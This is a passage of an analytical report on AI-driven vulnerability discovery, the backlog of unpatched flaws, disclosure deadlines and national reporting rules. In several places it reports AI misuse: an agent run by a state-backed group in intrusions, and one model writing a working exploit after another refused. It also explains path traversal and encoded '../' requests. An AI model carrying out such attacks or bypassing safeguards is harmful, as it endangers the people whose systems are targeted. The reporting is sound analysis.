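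Less is known about what attackers do with AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The agent did most of the work, from scouting the networks to sorting the stolen data. The group relied mainly on ordinary hacking tools, so the case shows that AI can make attacks cheaper and faster, but it is little evidence of whether attackers use AI to find new flaws in shared code.

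Attackers who find new flaws with AI have strong reason to keep them secret, and an exploit usually looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Public counts will therefore miss much of this activity. Because the published findings come from defenders, they may make AI look more useful for defence than it is.

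## 2026: Why fixes lag behind discoveries

An AI agent can find a flaw overnight, but users are no safer until several groups have each done part of the repair. Two vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other websites, illustrate the delay. In a timeline quoted by Willison (2026), the security company Wiz says its researchers found the first flaw on 19 August 2026 with help from Google and OpenAI models. By 21 August they had confirmed that a stranger could run commands on Drupal and WordPress sites without logging in. They reported the vulnerabilities on 24 August. PHP's security team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released the fixes on 21 October.

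Wiz found, confirmed and reported the problem in five days. The PHP team took another 58 days, 28 to acknowledge the reports and 30 to develop and release the fix. The timeline doesn't include a reason for the first four weeks, but a small team with a full inbox may not have reached these reports sooner.

### From a report to a safe computer

| Step | Who does it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
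| Check the report and judge its severity | Maintainers, or reviewers whom the finder hires | Hours to days per report at curl |
| Write and release the fix | Maintainers | 30 days for PHP, once the team had acknowledged the reports |
| Carry the fix back to older versions | Maintainers | The same day for PHP, never for some projects |
| Pass it on | Other packages' maintainers, Linux distributors, product vendors | Typically 10 to 151 days for each level of dependency |
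| Install it | Whoever runs the software | Two days for the top sites after Heartbleed, months or years for many others |

Checking a report means reproducing the failure and working out whether an attacker could cause it in practice. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says this takes hours to days per report for curl, and longer for better reports. Once he and his colleagues have confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. He also cites an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them. Contrast estimated the cost of that review at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, excluding any fixes.

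Maintainers then have to apply the fix to older versions, which is called backporting. Many organizations can't move to the newest PHP because their own programs might stop working, so the PHP team released the fix for four versions at once, 8.2 through 8.5, according to Schneier. The surrounding code may differ between versions, so a fix for one won't always work in another.

Many users get open-source code as part of a vendor's product, so they have to wait for the vendor as well as the open-source project to release a fix. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, points out that a flaw is fixed for users only when they install the update on their own devices, not when one vendor sends a patch to the next.

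Teams may also delay a fix on purpose. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. The most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28 per cent), followed by lack of time (22 per cent). Waiting can be reasonable, because a bad update to a hospital's booking system will cause trouble, while an attack might never come. Among teams with a dedicated role for AI threats, 43 per cent fixed most new alerts at once, compared with 23 per cent of other teams, though the first group may well be better staffed in general. AI also adds to the upkeep, since 60 per cent of respondents said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code.

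### Twenty-one reports and three patches a day

Anthropic's dashboard is the best public record of how these delays add up. On 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087, in 680 projects, and knew of 629 patches. Over those 164 days, that makes

(5,087 − 1,596) / 164 ≈ 21 reports a day, and

(629 − 97) / 164 ≈ 3.2 patches a day.

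The number still open was 4,458 (5,087 − 629). At the same pace, maintainers would need about 1,370 days, or nearly four years, to clear them, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The four-year figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, because many of the reports were new and patches take time. According to Garrity's breakdown of Anthropic's public ledger, the company had reported only about 2,300 flaws by 8 September, so some 2,800 reports were less than eight weeks old on 2 November. But even if all 629 patches were for the older flaws, 73 per cent of those flaws were still open after eight weeks or more.

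Some of the open reports may never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without a check by an outside firm, and warns that these may include false positives. curl's maintainers accepted only five of their 45 unreviewed reports as vulnerabilities, so much of the backlog could be ordinary bugs. Anthropic may also miss some fixes, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without replying or publishing an advisory. But in June, VulnCheck found that some patches on the list were older than Anthropic's reports, so those patches were not responses to them.

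VulnCheck gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, because it counts only the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. That number had risen by 15 since September. It is probably too low, because VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and a project usually publishes a CVE along with a fix. With either number, reports are arriving far faster than patches.

A further queue of findings hasn't reached the maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by 2 November, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,000 or so will be duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says that many are real and that it lacks the capacity to report them. The number of candidate findings grew by nearly 12,000 in the eight weeks to 2 November, or about 215 a day.

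### From worthless reports to too many good ones

curl's maintainers have had both kinds of trouble with AI reports. In 2025 most were worthless. Stenberg dissects one that described a function that doesn't exist, with a made-up crash and made-up debugger output to support it. Early in 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports and left HackerOne, the service it used to receive them. It returned to HackerOne a month later, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

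CyberScoop reports Stenberg's view that low-quality bug reports had tapered off since March, while the total kept rising. A maintainer can reject a report about an invented function in minutes, but an accurate report of a real bug takes longer because it needs careful reading, and it often turns out that no attacker could exploit the bug. Stenberg lists about 30 other projects with too many reports, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and wolfSSL.

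OpenSSL's security team told Poireault (2026) that its inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). If each took half a day, nine would take one person about a week, while 70 would keep nearly two people busy full time. Unlike OpenSSL, most projects have no paid staff.

Many of the new reports are also duplicates. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. People who report a flaw privately cannot see each other's reports, so maintainers have to read each one closely enough to spot duplicates.

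In March, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), told Axios that many bug reporters couldn't answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they had sent in (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and said that some now got hundreds at once. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes the incentive behind this as the credit reporters may get for submissions that leave maintainers with the work.

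Maintainers face similar pressure from code that strangers contribute. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes an October survey by the Linux Foundation of 234 contributors and maintainers. They estimated that about a quarter of proposed code changes were low-quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of those large projects named burnout as their main worry. The survey doesn't measure vulnerability reports, and its question groups low-quality code with AI-generated code, which may be good. But the same people usually read both proposed changes and vulnerability reports. Three in four maintainers now use AI to help vet what comes in.

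### Who pays for the work

Money for this work is scarce and unevenly spread. In 2024 the Linux Foundation took in $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, home of Log4j, took in $2.4 million (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). The comparison somewhat overstates the gap in security funding, since the Linux Foundation also spends money on conferences, training and other work. Apache depends largely on volunteers, and most companies that use its code pay nothing.

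AI companies have begun to contribute money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon's cloud business are among the firms providing $12.5 million to OpenSSF and its sister project Alpha-Omega, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. If the two projects split all of it among the 730 Python packages that matter most by Tsakpinis and colleagues' measure, each package would get about $17,000, with nothing left for other languages. That would pay an engineer for a few weeks in a rich country, or much longer in a poorer one.

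### Why a public fix gives the flaw away

Open-source developers usually work in public, so anyone can compare the code before and after a fix. If the new version checks a length, the old one presumably didn't. Attackers have always been able to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, but doing so takes much less skill and time with AI.

In August 2026, the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy was fixing a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a web library for the language OCaml. A web server should hand out files only from its public folder. With a path traversal flaw, a visitor can reach private files by asking for a file name containing "../", which means "go up one folder". Attackers often write the dots and slashes as codes such as %2e so that a simple filter misses them.

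About ten minutes after Madhavapeddy publicly proposed the fix, his own website began receiving requests with coded sequences of this kind, according to Willison (2026). Madhavapeddy then tested how much an attacker would need to know. Claude Fable refused to help, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a working exploit from a vague description in under a minute, as tl;dr sec reports. Madhavapeddy concluded that he could have been exploiting the flaw "well before the public patch was available" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

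The ten minutes are weaker evidence than the exploit, because automated scanners send path traversal requests to websites all the time. The timing could be a coincidence, although Madhavapeddy saw the same pattern as in his bug. The exploit shows that a short hint can be enough, at least for a simple flaw. It also shows that one company's safeguards don't help much when a rival's model will do the task. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster.

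Well-meant disclosure policies now also give attackers hints. Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has publicly named the affected project and product within about a week of reporting a bug, so that downstream vendors can prepare. Willis introduced the policy to shorten the delay before users get a fix. A product's name is a far vaguer hint than "path traversal in cohttp", but attackers can still use it to decide where to point their agents.

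The danger lasts longer when a project publishes a fix but leaves it out of the version people use. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes scanning for such cases. The maintainers had fixed the flaw in the main development code but not in the latest release. They usually knew it was a security fix, and the public note on the change often cited the advisory. Nisimi blames manual work and neglected automation, especially in projects with few maintainers. His scans returned thousands of matches, which aren't confirmed vulnerabilities, but an attacker could run the same search.

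Attackers move quickly when they want to exploit a flaw. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports that someone scanned for a vulnerability in PraisonAI, a tool for running teams of AI agents, 3 hours and 44 minutes after its disclosure. The scan doesn't show that anyone broke in, and the flaw was easy to exploit because the software came with its login check switched off. The attacks on React2Shell, which also began within hours, are stronger evidence. But attackers chose these flaws, and VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of Anthropic's 442 CVEs, so the typical time to exploitation for an AI-found flaw is still unknown.

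### Thirty days instead of ninety

An embargo works only as long as nobody else finds the flaw. In April, Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his processes were "bursting at the seams" under a 90-day limit. He was inclined to assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found with AI, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. That month CPANSec, the security group for Perl's packages, cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14, which displeased some package authors.

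Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes a similar change. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it reduces the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already using remains seven days. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details.

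A shorter deadline has a cost too, because a flaw that becomes public before the patch is ready is available to every attacker. A simple model shows when the change is worthwhile. Suppose other people rediscover a share a of such flaws in a year, at a steady rate. The chance that somebody finds a given flaw within t days is then

1 − (1 − a)^(t/365).

Suppose also that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker, that maintainers use all the time they get, and that under the 90-day deadline they always finish the patch. Under the 30-day deadline, some share of flaws go public without a patch. The last column gives the share at which the 30-day deadline is no longer an improvement.

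| Rediscovered in a year | Found within 30 days | Found within 90 days | Break-even share published unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's estimate, 2017) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 20% (Herr, Schneier and Morris's upper figure, 2017) | 1.8% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 83% (an invented case) | 14% | 36% | 26% |

At the old rediscovery rates, a 90-day embargo made sense because hardly anyone else would find the flaw before it ended. If AI raises the rediscovery rate to five flaws in six, a 30-day deadline is better as long as no more than about a quarter of maintainers miss it. Anthropic believes that rediscovery is rising and that AI can speed up fixes, but it hasn't published a rate for either.

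At the 2026 pace, far more than a quarter would miss a 30-day deadline, because 73 per cent of Anthropic's older reports were still open after eight weeks. That figure includes minor reports, and a firm deadline may persuade maintainers to deal with serious ones first. But the PHP team, which had a very serious flaw to fix, would also have missed the deadline. It acknowledged Wiz's report on 21 September, two days before the 30 days ran out.

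The exceptions will therefore matter a lot. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, which would have taken PHP only to 7 October. Anthropic can also adjust a deadline for an unusually complex repair, and it will agree on a timetable with the vendor for critical infrastructure and flaws in internet standards. Some maintainers have already missed the 90-day deadline for serious flaws, and in mid-November Anthropic began giving them 30 days' notice before it publishes the reports. The new deadlines don't apply to OSS Scanner's unreviewed findings, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company didn't say which deadline does.

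### More CVEs, with less information about each

The people who install fixes have a growing number of vulnerabilities to deal with. In mid-2026, forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected roughly 66,000 new CVEs for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450. At that pace, the year will end with about 109,000, more than twice the total for 2025.

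Reports of serious flaws have also increased. In June 2026, 21 organizations reported about 1,500 high- or critical-severity CVEs, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, which used data from Epoch AI. Epoch AI (2026) later revised the record before Mythos from roughly 440 to roughly 490, lowering the ratio to about three. It thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise, but that more people may also have started looking for flaws.

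A CVE entry is of limited use on its own. The American standards agency NIST runs a public database where it adds a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products, which is called enrichment. Security tools in many countries use that list to match a new CVE to the software an organization runs. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized certain groups of CVEs, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Flaws that attackers are known to be using come first, and NIST aims to enrich them within one business day.

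That order is sensible for an agency that can't do everything, but the remaining CVEs get less help. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* predicts that most CVEs published after 1 March will get no score or product list from NIST. Sonatype sells a replacement, so it benefits from this warning. Still, a hospital that relies on the free database may not learn that a new flaw affects its software until attackers have exploited the flaw elsewhere. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that a proposed amendment to an American defence bill would make enrichment part of the CVE programme's official mission.

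### What the new programmes deliver

Several programmes, most of them from 2026, now help maintainers and users at different steps.

| Programme | Run by | What it delivers | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS Scanner | Anthropic | Reports that no person has checked | Maintainers who sign up |
| MDASH pilot | GitHub and Microsoft | 99 checked reports | Six open-source projects |
| CodeMender | Google | 72 security fixes from April to October 2025 | Open-source projects |
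| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Help with package versions that are at risk | Red Hat's business customers |

OSS Scanner tells maintainers about flaws sooner but leaves all the checking to them. Anthropic started it because its own reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This condition is fair, but it excludes the overloaded projects that most need help.

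MDASH, by contrast, uses teams of AI agents both to find flaws and to test whether an attacker could exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). In the pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). That is about 16 per project, whereas curl received 45 unchecked reports in a single email. Since checking takes longer than fixing at curl, a programme that does the checking probably saves maintainers more time than one that only finds more flaws. Someone still has to pay for such a programme, though, and the pilot covered only six projects.

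Several coalitions want to speed up repairs. Besides Lightwell, which began in May with $5 billion in backing, Poireault lists Athena, from the software company Chainguard, and Akrites, from the Linux Foundation. The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) comes from the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector, and the chipmaker NVIDIA started the Open Secure AI Alliance in July. The American government announced its own clearing house, Gold Eagle, the same month. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had approached the company because AI models were finding flaws that the banks were "not equipped to fix".

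AI can write patches too, but many of them don't work. 1Password's research lab had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six recent CVEs and graded each one, according to Pixee's *The Sandbox Leaked and the Human Waved It Through*. On average, 26 per cent were clean fixes, 49.3 per cent left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and 20.1 per cent fixed it by changing what the program does.

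A patch that leaves a way in can do harm if a maintainer accepts it. The project closes the report, users think they are safe, and the published change shows attackers where to look. Running the original exploit again won't catch the mistake if the patch blocks only that one path. The average comes from just six CVEs, so a single hard one could lower it a good deal, and stronger models have come out since. Human programmers also make this mistake. After the first Log4j fix, users had to consider three more releases in the same month. But a maintainer who knows that three in four AI patches are flawed must examine each one, which takes the same scarce time as examining a report.

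The coalitions also have to decide who gets a fix first. In *Security and Vendor response*, Saini writes that companies selling responses to AI-found flaws commonly collect findings in a private clearing house, write and test the fixes under embargo, and deliver repaired packages to paying subscribers or approved members before the public hears of the flaw. The companies justify this by pointing out that attackers can turn a public patch into an exploit within hours.

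That reason is sound, but it also applies to their own early deliveries. Any subscriber can compare the repaired package with the public one to see what changed, and having more subscribers makes it more likely that one of them will leak the difference or work for an attacker. If that happens, a bank in the coalition already has its fix, but a clinic that downloads the same package for free is exposed, and the package's maintainers may not yet have released a fix.

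## 2021 to 2026: National rules for code used in every country

Most of the code that a country's hospitals and banks run on comes from people its government has no authority over. The government can still restrict how that code reaches its own networks and regulate companies that sell software or search it for flaws.

### Mirrors and the hundred-minute window

Many Chinese developers install packages from mirrors, which are local copies of package registries, mainly because connections to servers abroad are slow. Examples include npmmirror for JavaScript and Tsinghua University's copy of PyPI for Python. These mirrors update automatically, so they copy malicious releases too, and they may keep them longer than the registry does. When Wenbo Guo and colleagues collected malicious Python packages for a study in 2023, they could still get some from mirrors after PyPI had removed them.

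A slower mirror isn't safer on average. Suppose one copies the whole registry once a day. ChainDrop's malicious version of keyv was npm's default for 100 minutes, and a day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance that the daily copy falls in that window is 100/1,440, or about 7 per cent. But if it does, everyone who uses the mirror gets the bad version until the next copy a day later. The average exposure is

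100/1,440 × 1,440 = 100 minutes,

which is what it would have been without the mirror. The mirror has replaced a short exposure with a small chance of a long one, and all of its users would suffer that one together.

A mirror limits harm if its operator holds back each new release for a few days and drops any that security companies flag in the meantime. Fixes for known flaws would need to skip this wait, as they skip Dependabot's three-day wait. One operator could protect millions of developers this way, but would also decide what they may install. Anyone who broke into the mirror could add malicious code to every package on it.

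### Forks, disconnected networks and local software

Russia and China also have their own versions of some shared open-source software. Astra Linux, which many Russian government bodies use, derives from Debian, and openEuler, which Huawei started, uses the Linux kernel. Like the forks of OpenSSL, they inherit old flaws, and their developers have to bring in each fix from the original project, which may delay repairs. A national fork can avoid a malicious release only by adopting new versions late, as Debian's stable version did with XZ.

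National code-hosting sites such as China's Gitee and Russia's GitFlic keep copies of code at home, which protects developers from losing access if a foreign site cuts them off. In 2019, for example, GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. But hosting a copy at home doesn't change what is in the code. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, also because of sanctions, and Russia's digital ministry talked of building a separate community. Russian computers continued to run the same kernel, but fewer Russians were in a position to fix it upstream.

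Disconnecting a network from the internet limits harm when an attacker has to send commands or collect data, which is why it protected some SolarWinds customers and would have stopped the usual attack on Log4j. It does much less against code that destroys data without waiting for instructions, because someone still has to bring in updates, and those can include a malicious release. Disconnected machines also tend to get fixes late.

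A compromise can spread abroad even from software that only one country uses. NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian tax program to other countries through the internal networks of multinational companies, so segmenting those networks would have contained the damage better than the national border did.

### What time it was

The malicious version of keyv was npm's default from about 09:35 to 11:15 UTC on a Tuesday. That was late morning and lunchtime in Paris, afternoon in Delhi, and 5:35 to 7:15 a.m. in New York and Ohio, where a developer was probably asleep. Two of the first companies whose packages the worm infected were French and British.

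The time of day gives only weak protection. ServiceTitan, a Californian company, had infected packages before 6:20 a.m. Pacific time. Build servers run at night, and ServiceTitan also has engineers in Armenia, where it was already afternoon. In 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update for only 78 minutes, starting just after midnight in New York, and large American companies still lost billions because their servers were on. An attack at night can spare people's laptops, but it only delays the infection if the worm is still spreading when they wake up.

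Of all these barriers, then, deliberate waiting, separated networks and really different products limit harm. Automatic mirrors and forks mostly change when it arrives.

### China's two-day rule

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that supplies a network product, whether hardware or software, must report any flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days of learning of it. If the flaw is in someone else's component, the company must also tell the upstream supplier. People who find flaws generally may not publish details before a fix exists, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's own supplier.

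Log4Shell tested the rule within three months. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021, which the rule allowed, since Apache supplies Log4j. MIIT said it learned of the flaw from a security organisation on 9 December, 15 days later. Later that month, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its system for sharing threat information. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't realised at first how serious the flaw was.

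It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rule, which only encourages people who find flaws in other suppliers' products to report them to MIIT. But Alibaba used Log4j in its own products, so it was also a supplier and may have been required to report the flaw. The penalty was mild, but Chinese companies will have understood that they should tell MIIT when they find flaws in shared code.

Critics worry that the Chinese state learns of flaws before anyone can fix them. The PHP flaws of 2026 took 58 days from report to fix. If a Chinese supplier had learned of them on the first day and reported them on time, MIIT would have known for 56 days before users could get the fix. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how reports to MIIT can reach bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad.

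The evidence that China has used the rule in this way is weaker. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained an increase in Chinese groups' use of previously unknown flaws. That inference rests on timing, and other things changed that year too. The Cyber Safety Review Board shared the worry but found no sign that China had exploited Log4Shell before it became public.

There is also a reasonable case for a rule of this kind. A government that doesn't know about a flaw can't protect its power grid from it, and almost no government heard about Heartbleed before the public did. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about flaws in their products. Other governments want such knowledge too, and NotPetya spread with an exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use. But China requires companies to tell MIIT about flaws that nobody has repaired or attacked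 yet, and the country's spies would like to know about them. A rule that required companies to report only flaws already under attack would keep much of the defensive benefit.

### The European Union's 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are known to be exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The deadlines are on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

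If a Dutch company that sells routers learns at 09:00 on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the routers' encryption library, it must send an early warning by 09:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 09:00 on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification.

The company files its reports once, on a shared platform that sends them to the Dutch computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and normally, at the same time, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Dutch team passes them to its counterparts in every member state where the router is available, though it may delay this in exceptional cases if sharing them would itself be risky. The law covers products sold in the EU, as ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*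 (2026) explains, so a manufacturer in Osaka that sells in the EU has the same duties.

The platform holds sensitive information too, but at least one attacker already knows about each exploited flaw in it. The drawback of the narrow scope is that most flaws never qualify. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, for example, the duty would have covered only the two that attackers are known to have used.

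A volunteer who publishes open-source code without doing business with it has no duties under the Act. An organization, typically a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use is called a steward. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers and face no fines, but they must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development.

Official guidance is a little unclear about when stewards' duties begin. ENISA's factsheet lists manufacturers and stewards side by side and gives no later date for stewards. But OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) gives their start date as 11 December 2027. The later date fits the Act better, because the article on stewards isn't among the parts that apply early.

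The law may affect volunteers sooner than that. A manufacturer that traces an attack to an open-source component is responsible for reporting it but, as OpenSSF points out, may well ask the project for help. The maintainer doesn't have to answer, but if 200 manufacturers use the same library, they could send its maintainer 200 urgent emails in a day, each with a 24-hour deadline to meet.

Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was working by mid-September. The Act also provides for voluntary reporting, but this was missing at the launch, so a maintainer who wanted to warn the authorities had to use another route. There is little public evidence yet on whether manufacturers report on time or whether the reports help anyone.

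A European duty that starts in December 2027 may do more for shared code. Manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component will have to tell its maintainers and share any fix they have written. At present a company can repair its own copy and leave the flaw in everyone else's. Maintainers will still have to check each fix, but the ones they accept would go into the shared code and from there to users in every country.

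### One catalogue, one paying government

All these rules depend on people in different countries knowing that they are talking about the same flaw. They identify each flaw by its CVE number, under a programme that the American government pays for. On 15 April 2025 MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme, warned that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for eleven months.

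Old entries would have survived a shutdown because many organizations keep copies, but new flaws could have ended up without a shared name. If a supplier in Ohio and a security team in Osaka use different names for the same flaw, a scanning tool may count it twice or fail to match it to the affected product. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* describes the episode as a "fire drill" for American lawmakers and treats both the fragmentation and the collapse of the catalogue as dangers to banks.

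Europe has since built two alternatives. ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. It has its own numbers but takes much of its content from CVE, so it would soon run short of new entries if CVE stopped. Luxembourg's response centre, CIRCL, started GCVE, a system in which approved organizations each assign numbers from their own range without asking a central office. GCVE could continue without American money, but two organizations can more easily give the same flaw different numbers. Choosing between one catalogue and several involves the same trade-off as choosing between one library and several, except that a shared name becomes more useful as more people use it. A common catalogue funded by several governments would probably serve everyone better than three competing ones.

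The catalogue has problems with workload as well as money. At a forum in July, the CVE Program (2026) heard that AI was adding to the work at every stage, including assigning numbers.

### Gold Eagle

The American government's response to the large number of bugs being found is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order put the Treasury in charge, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA, and made participation voluntary for companies.

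Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Software then removes duplicates and helps analyse and rank the reports. Reports that need coordination go to the institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, which contacts the maintainers or suppliers. A team of industry and government engineers is supposed to help write the fixes. At the clearinghouse's launch in mid-July, officials said they were still building a system to distribute the results without leaks, The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported.

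Much else about Gold Eagle is unknown. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted that the open-source organizations taking part were unnamed. The government hasn't named the AI companies either, though Anthropic has said it would participate. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found it unclear how the initiative would work with the industry coalitions or pay for its central system. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months.

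The legal basis for sharing information is also uncertain. Companies that share it rely on a 2015 law that shields them from lawsuits. Congress has extended the law only for short periods, and the current extension expires on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Banks and utilities want an extension to 2035. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advised participants to look for other protection, such as contracts, in case the law lapses.

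| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rule | Suppliers, by law | Any flaw in their products | Two days | MIIT |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, by law | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | 24 hours for the first warning | A national CSIRT and ENISA |
| Gold Eagle | Anyone, voluntarily | Any flaw, especially one found with AI | None | VINCE |

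Like MIIT's database, Gold Eagle collects unrepaired flaws. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris calls such a collection a "bug jackpot" for hackers. Foreign governments will also wonder whether American spies can see the collection, since the NSA helped set it up. The voluntary design reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, and a published rule against using the reports for attacks would help.

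Gold Eagle could help a maintainer in Madrid quite a lot. If the programme sends one checked report with a working fix instead of thirty unchecked ones, the maintainer saves days and users everywhere get the repair. It could also publicise fixes that users have written for old, unsupported versions. But maintainers aren't promised any of the engineers' time, and researchers abroad will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to projects. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that avoiding duplicate searches "only works on the people inside the tent".

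Hospitals and banks abroad get less under the White House (2026) announcement. The information goes to defenders in the federal government and the private sector, the critical infrastructure companies involved are American, and foreign authorities have no role. If American operators get a fix before its public release, everyone else has to wait, like the clinic outside a paying coalition. Governments do cooperate on general advice, but this doesn't provide fixes. According to Inside Privacy, CISA, the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese agencies jointly issued guidance on handling reports on 15 July.

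### Eighteen days in June

Access to the AI models that find flaws has also come to depend on an organization's country. On the day of Trump's order, Anthropic announced that about 150 new organizations would join the roughly 50 already using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they are based in more than 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible, because a fix by a supplier with customers in many countries protects all of them. However, most countries still had no organization in the programme.

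Ten days later the American government went in the opposite direction. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

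The government was concerned that someone could get around the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. The legal ground it cited was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought this risk had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but called a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented. Earlier official opinions had held that using software remotely isn't an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo questioned this new use of export law in a letter to the department, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

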